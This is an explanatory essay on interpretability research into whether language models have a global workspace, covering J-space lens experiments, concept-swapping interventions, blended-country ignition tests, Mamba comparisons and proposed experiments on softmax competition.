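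This result is imperfect evidence of access because the requested name is also the answer, so a rise in its rank could reflect preparation to say it. Another example is harder to explain that way. A picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. Asking for the object on the left made "blue" more readable in many of the later layers, and asking for the one on the right did the same for "yellow", although neither question was about colour. When the model had to ignore the book and name the other object, "book" was less readable than when the model was asked directly about the cup, although the answer was "cup" both times.

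The interventions correspond to the last step of the audit. The researchers showed the model a national flag and replaced the part of its internal vectors that represented the country with the corresponding part from another flag. When they switched Canada to Australia, the model's answer for the capital changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". The results depended heavily on which directions they used to represent the country. Exchanging only the directions for the two countries' names changed the model's answer to the question "Which country?", but its answer for the capital was still "Ottawa". Replacing five directions per country, chosen to reconstruct the model's own vectors, redirected nearly every capital, while using a list of about eight spellings and variants of each name redirected fewer than half. Later computation evidently uses more than a concept's name.

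The same replacement also worked across tasks, which asked for the country's name, capital, continent, currency code, three-letter code, internet domain and calling code. The larger sets of directions redirected most answers, although calling codes were less reliable. When Ireland was switched to Tunisia, for instance, the capital became "Tunis" and the currency code "TND", but the domain and calling code did not become Tunisia's. This is much closer to access than a large weight in one head is, because many different computations can evidently use the same content.

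To test whether the country content was enough, the researchers also inserted it into a run in which the model was given only a grey image. With 35 directions per country, this recovered about 85% of the capitals. To test whether the content was needed, they replaced it in the normal run with the corresponding part from the grey-image run. The content passed both tests in only 15% of cases, so the model often had some other way to reach the capital. Across nine models from three families, larger models depended less on the country content. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a content went unused, particularly in a large model.

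A workspace should select contents and make them available to several tasks, but neither result establishes that contents compete for entry to a workspace. The researchers wrote the replacement into every layer of the language part and asked each question in a separate run. The outcome shows that many computations can use a country's representation, but not that the representation had to win a competition first. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* acknowledges that it has not identified how selected information is broadcast.

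These interventions also changed vectors and did not show which attention weights had brought the content there. An experiment could test this by tracing which heads carry the country from the image to the later positions, then swapping what one of them delivers. If that head controlled entry to a common store, all seven answers should change together. If competition is separate in each head, one swap might change the currency but not the capital.

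## Look for competition at the level of the whole model

Each head computes its attention weights separately, but competition could still emerge across the whole model if training led many heads to give high weight to the same content and low weight to competing content. The most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. They found a small set of internal representations that behave in several ways like the contents of a workspace, and some of their experiments are relevant to whether these contents compete.

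### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The set consists of what the model is poised to put into words. To find it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer and position alters the final vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

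Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The model multiplies a final vector by a matrix $W_U$ to score every token in its vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction at layer $\ell$ that makes the model more likely to say a particular token, now or later. The Jacobian lens ranks tokens by comparing a vector with all these directions. The averaging filters out vectors that lead to a word in only one context.

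The J-space contains every vector formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights, usually no more than 25. It shares the residual stream with everything else the model represents and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation there. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main test model used by Gurnee and colleagues, meaningful contents appear about 38% of the way through the layers and last until about 92%, after which the lens mostly shows the next token.

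Other computations use these contents. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lens, although the text never mentions it. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, such replacements redirected 42 of 48 answers about countries, but none of 48 about relations between numbers.

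Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounts for about 6 or 7% of its variance, and the rest. When they swapped only the J-space part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest instead, this happened in 5% of trials. These results make the J-space a good candidate for a shared store, but many parts of a model could read from a shared store even if its contents didn't compete for entry.

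### Two countries in one vector

To look for something like ignition, Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the two names' starting vectors, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the vector at that position in every layer. They then measured how far it had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. As a formula, this share is

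$$\frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold and then switched to nearly 1. The measure doesn't use the lens, so the lens cannot have produced the switch.

A few layers into the model, the lens already showed pure country names but not blended ones. By layer 38, one of the two names appeared even for the most ambiguous blends. For those blends, the shares clustered around 0.5 in early layers. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part had split into two clusters near 0 and 1. Many shares for the rest of the vector were still in between, and they split later and less cleanly.

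This resembles the two clusters of responses in human recordings, but those came from repeating one stimulus. Here the trials used different sentences, and each could have its own threshold. A blend that is balanced on average would then put some sentences on one side and some on the other, even if no single input was unstable.

The two countries' shares of the blend also always add up to one, so the test shows which of two contents wins, but not whether a faint content with no rival would fail to enter.

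### How much fits, and what pushes it out

Gurnee and colleagues estimated capacity by rebuilding each residual stream vector from more and more lens directions until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. In the workspace layers, this typically took about 25 directions. But several directions can describe one idea. For example, "whale", "ocean" and "swimming" all appeared after the model had read only the word "shark".

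A test with lists of 80 words gives a better estimate of how many separate contents fit. At each comma, a word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present, however long the list became, and any single layer held just one or two. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only a few, so it was apparently representing the category rather than remembering its members.

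A new category replaced the old one quickly. After eight animal names, a single colour was enough to fill the top ranks with colour words. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed there throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block's start. Individual words could persist for a long time within a block, so the change of topic, rather than the passage of time, must have removed them.

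This looks like competition for limited space, but the test's use of rankings weakens that reading. Only 25 tokens can rank in the top 25 of a layer, so a rising colour word pushes another word down even if that word's own activity stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues varied the cut-off and found similar results for capacity, but rankings have this problem at any cut-off. Measuring the strength of the animal directions themselves would show whether the colours suppress them.

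The other difficulty is that each position has its own vector. At the comma after the first colour, the model builds a new J-space state in which animals play little part, but the vectors at the earlier commas do not change. Later heads can still retrieve the animals from those vectors, whereas people have no such perfect record of a content that has lost its place in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, because of attention, the model does not need to carry the J-space's contents forward, so the J-space may change more abruptly from token to token than a human workspace does over time.

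### Two silent tasks at once

If places in the J-space are scarce, holding one content should make it harder to process another. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently concentrating on two things. In one version, these were two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. In the other, they were a concept and an arithmetic problem, 3² − 2. Wherever one task's content ranked in the lens's top ten, they checked whether the other's did too. In the control, they took the second task's content from a separate prompt that set only that task:

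| Silent tasks | Both present at the same token | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and an arithmetic answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts hardly interfered with each other, but a concept and a computed answer almost never appeared together at the same token. Ranking alone cannot explain this, because the same top-ten rule allowed two concepts to appear together when a concept and an answer rarely did. The interference therefore seems to depend on the work involved as well as the number of items.

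Overall, performance fell moderately when the model had two silent tasks. The arithmetic answer appeared somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when it was the only silent task, and in 72% when the model also had to hold a concept. The model mostly handled both tasks by dividing the tokens between them. In one example, the concept appeared at the end of "crook", partway through "crookedly", and the answer at "on". This division avoids much of the shortage that a single store would create.

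Another experiment shows that the J-space can help hold a response back. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the "France" direction from layers 38 to 54 made the model give the forbidden answer about five times as often, but the model could still name France when asked. The representation of France evidently helps the model avoid answering "France". However, this suppresses a response rather than a rival's entry to the workspace.

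### A few heads carry much of the content

The J-space would be more like a common store if the same heads carried its contents from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads whose value and output matrices pass on lens directions strongly while keeping them distinct. They called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers broadcast heads.

Switching off these heads changed the J-space much more than the output. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the lens remained, compared with 86% when the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

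The model's ability to report a concept depends heavily on the broadcast heads. In one test, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and they added the lens direction for a concept such as "lightning" while it read the question. The model named the implanted concept 54% of the time with its heads intact and 9% of the time without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads caused no such drop.

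This is evidence that concepts share transport, but not that they compete for it, because the experiment did not test whether carrying one concept blocks another. Gurnee and colleagues also selected the heads by what they copy, not by how they distribute attention. Still, these heads are a likely place for softmax competition to affect access. If only a few heads carry a concept to the position where the model reports it, losing attention weight in those heads could matter much more than losing it in most others.

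### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Gurnee and colleagues report some competition for access to the J-space but say it is unclear whether this mirrors the sharp ignition seen in the brain. They found no clearly separate modules, and the broadcast runs forward through the layers instead of around recurrent loops. They suggest that depth may substitute for recurrence, since a stack of layers can reproduce one step of a recurrent network per layer.

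The researchers have not identified what lets a representation into the workspace. The task has some influence. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions of a passage when the model had to name the next word's part of speech, but at none when it only had to predict the word. It still correctly predicted an adjective, so it was using the information both times, but the task affected whether that information became available for report.

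After Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition remained to be fully demonstrated, the Anthropic team added the analyses of blended names and paired tasks. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these point to a system with limited capacity but do not know whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace. The experiment they consider decisive would vary the strength of one stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. If ignition occurs, early layers should respond in proportion to that strength, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. Even then, a single pass through a transformer would lack the recurrent loops that sustain a content in the brain.

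In a commentary largely from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long extend their distinction between a mere set of accessible representations and a unified stream into three claims of increasing strength:

- For a privileged set, they find strong support.
- For a privileged stream, they see signs but are not convinced.
- A GWT workspace is a stream that also connects specialized modules and broadcasts the same content to all of them. The experiments do not establish this.

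The best sign of a stream is that earlier contents shape later ones. While the model silently worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 17, 21, 42 and 49 in turn. The capacity results are less certain because the lens covers only concepts with single-token names and may miss other active ones. Butlin and colleagues also find the broadcast-head result inconclusive. The heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space or copy it imperfectly.

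Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory. His explanation doesn't require competition. If many circuits produce and use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, just as programmers agree on a common interface.

Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping directions had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think of something had a moderate effect on the lens. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. In the two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results don't show that the model reasoned through the intermediate. Nanda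 lists no replications of the tests of blending, list capacity, paired tasks or broadcast heads, and he is not persuaded of every detail in the part of the paper that contains most of those tests. The evidence for a privileged set is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for competition within it.

### How much of this softmax explains

The blended countries share one position, so they don't compete with each other in any head's softmax. If the attention weights stayed fixed, each head would combine the values linearly and largely preserve the proportions of the blend.

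The weights can change, however, because the blended position supplies a query. Suppose that country A's query prefers one earlier word and country B's prefers another, and that the difference between their logits rises steadily from −5 to 5 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The first word's share of their combined weight is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(2\alpha-1)}}$$

which climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 while $\alpha$ goes from 0.28 to 0.72. Softmax could sharpen the blend indirectly in this way.

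Feed-forward networks could also push shares towards 0 or 1 without positions competing with each other. If each layer turned a share $x$ into $3x^2 - 2x^3$, a share of 0.45 would become 0.43, 0.39, 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.02 over seven layers. A share of 0.55 would move towards 1 just as fast.

Mamba models, which have no softmax attention, help to separate these explanations. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the Jacobian lens to their residual streams and to their recurrent states, the running summaries that they carry from token to token. They repeated the country test and reported the width of the transition, the change in $\alpha$ that takes the response from 10% to 90%. A response that simply followed the blend would have a width of 0.8. They also counted how many words from a long list remained among the lens's top five tokens:

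| Model | Type | Transition width, residual stream | Words in residual stream | Words in recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Transformer | 0.10 | 0.7 | – |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.41 | 2.1 | – |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Mamba and attention | 0.37 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba | 0.30 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Mamba | 0.23 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | Mamba | 0.94 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

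(For models with a recurrent state, Wang and Reid give the state's count and the sum of both counts, and the residual figures are the differences. The Qwen figures come from their earlier study.)

Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 settled on one country more sharply than Pythia, a transformer of about the same size, so sharp settling does not require softmax attention. Recurrence doesn't guarantee it either, because Mamba-3 showed no sharpening in its residual stream, and the recurrent states had widths between 0.85 and 0.98 in all four models that have them.

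The word counts are also evidence against softmax as the source of the small capacity. The residual streams of the three Mamba models held about one earlier word or less, much like Qwen's. Their recurrent states held several more, probably because a Mamba model cannot retrieve information from earlier positions and has to carry forward what it will need. A transformer can leave a word at its original position and retrieve it later, so a short list in the lens does not mean that the other words are unavailable to the model.

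Wang and Reid warn that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in training data, size and ability. Any of these differences could explain Qwen's narrow transition. In an earlier study, they also found workspace-like representations in looped transformers, which keep attention but run the same layers several times. The loops changed where in the computation researchers could read and edit these representations. The lens therefore works beyond standard transformers, but finding readable contents in a looped model does not show that those contents compete.

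Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, seems at first to give the opposite result. Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from each layer of 12 models. The index is the steepness $\beta$ of an S-shaped curve fitted to the classifiers' accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

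The index averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, and Rahbar attributes the gap to attention acting as a global broadcast. But the index measures how abruptly information becomes readable from layer to layer, whether or not other information competes with it, so Mamba can have a lower index and still settle a blend more sharply than a transformer of its size.

The averages are also unreliable. In 23% of the fits, $\beta$ reached the maximum of 300 that Rahbar allowed. Excluding those fits lowered the averages to 77.2 and 36.4, though the gap remained. By Rahbar's definition, the transition from 10% to 90% takes $4.39/\beta$ layers, which is 0.03 of a layer for an index of 130 and 0.06 for an index of 69. Measurements taken only at whole layers can hardly distinguish the two.

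Three of Rahbar's four advance predictions failed. One failure bears directly on ignition, since clearer inputs did not consistently produce steeper transitions. Another concerned Huginn, a transformer that repeats a block of layers. Rahbar expected it to have the highest index, but it scored 111.0 across its layers, below the average for standard transformers. It scored 234.8 across its repetitions, so information in this model becomes readable more abruptly between repetitions than between layers. This fits the idea that repeated processing can produce abrupt changes, but Huginn also uses attention, so we can't tell which of the two is responsible.

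### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could find out what sharpens the country blend by controlling one part of a transformer at a time. In one run, they would fix the attention weights at the blended position to the average of their values for the two pure names and let the feed-forward networks respond normally. In another, they would let the attention weights respond normally and make each feed-forward network output a proportional mixture of its outputs for the two names. If the sharp switch appeared only in the first run, softmax would not be its source. If it appeared only in the second, the attention weights would be its source. If it appeared in neither, both parts would be necessary.

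Testing for a contest between positions requires a different text, with the rivals in separate places. For example, the text could place one parcel in Peru and another in Chile, followed by several questions that could concern either. A researcher could raise the logit of the Peru position in one broadcast head, at the position where the model prepares its answer. Ordinary softmax would then reduce Chile's weight in that head. If there is one contest shared across the model, Chile should also fade from the J-space, lose weight in later heads whose logits nobody changed directly, and become less available for all the questions.

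The same test should then be repeated on models with the same size and training data that differ only in whether they use softmax or sigmoid attention. With sigmoid attention, raising Peru's logit takes no weight from Chile in that head. If Chile still faded from the J-space just as much, the competition would have to come from later processing. If it faded only in the softmax model, competition within many separate heads would have produced competition across the whole model.
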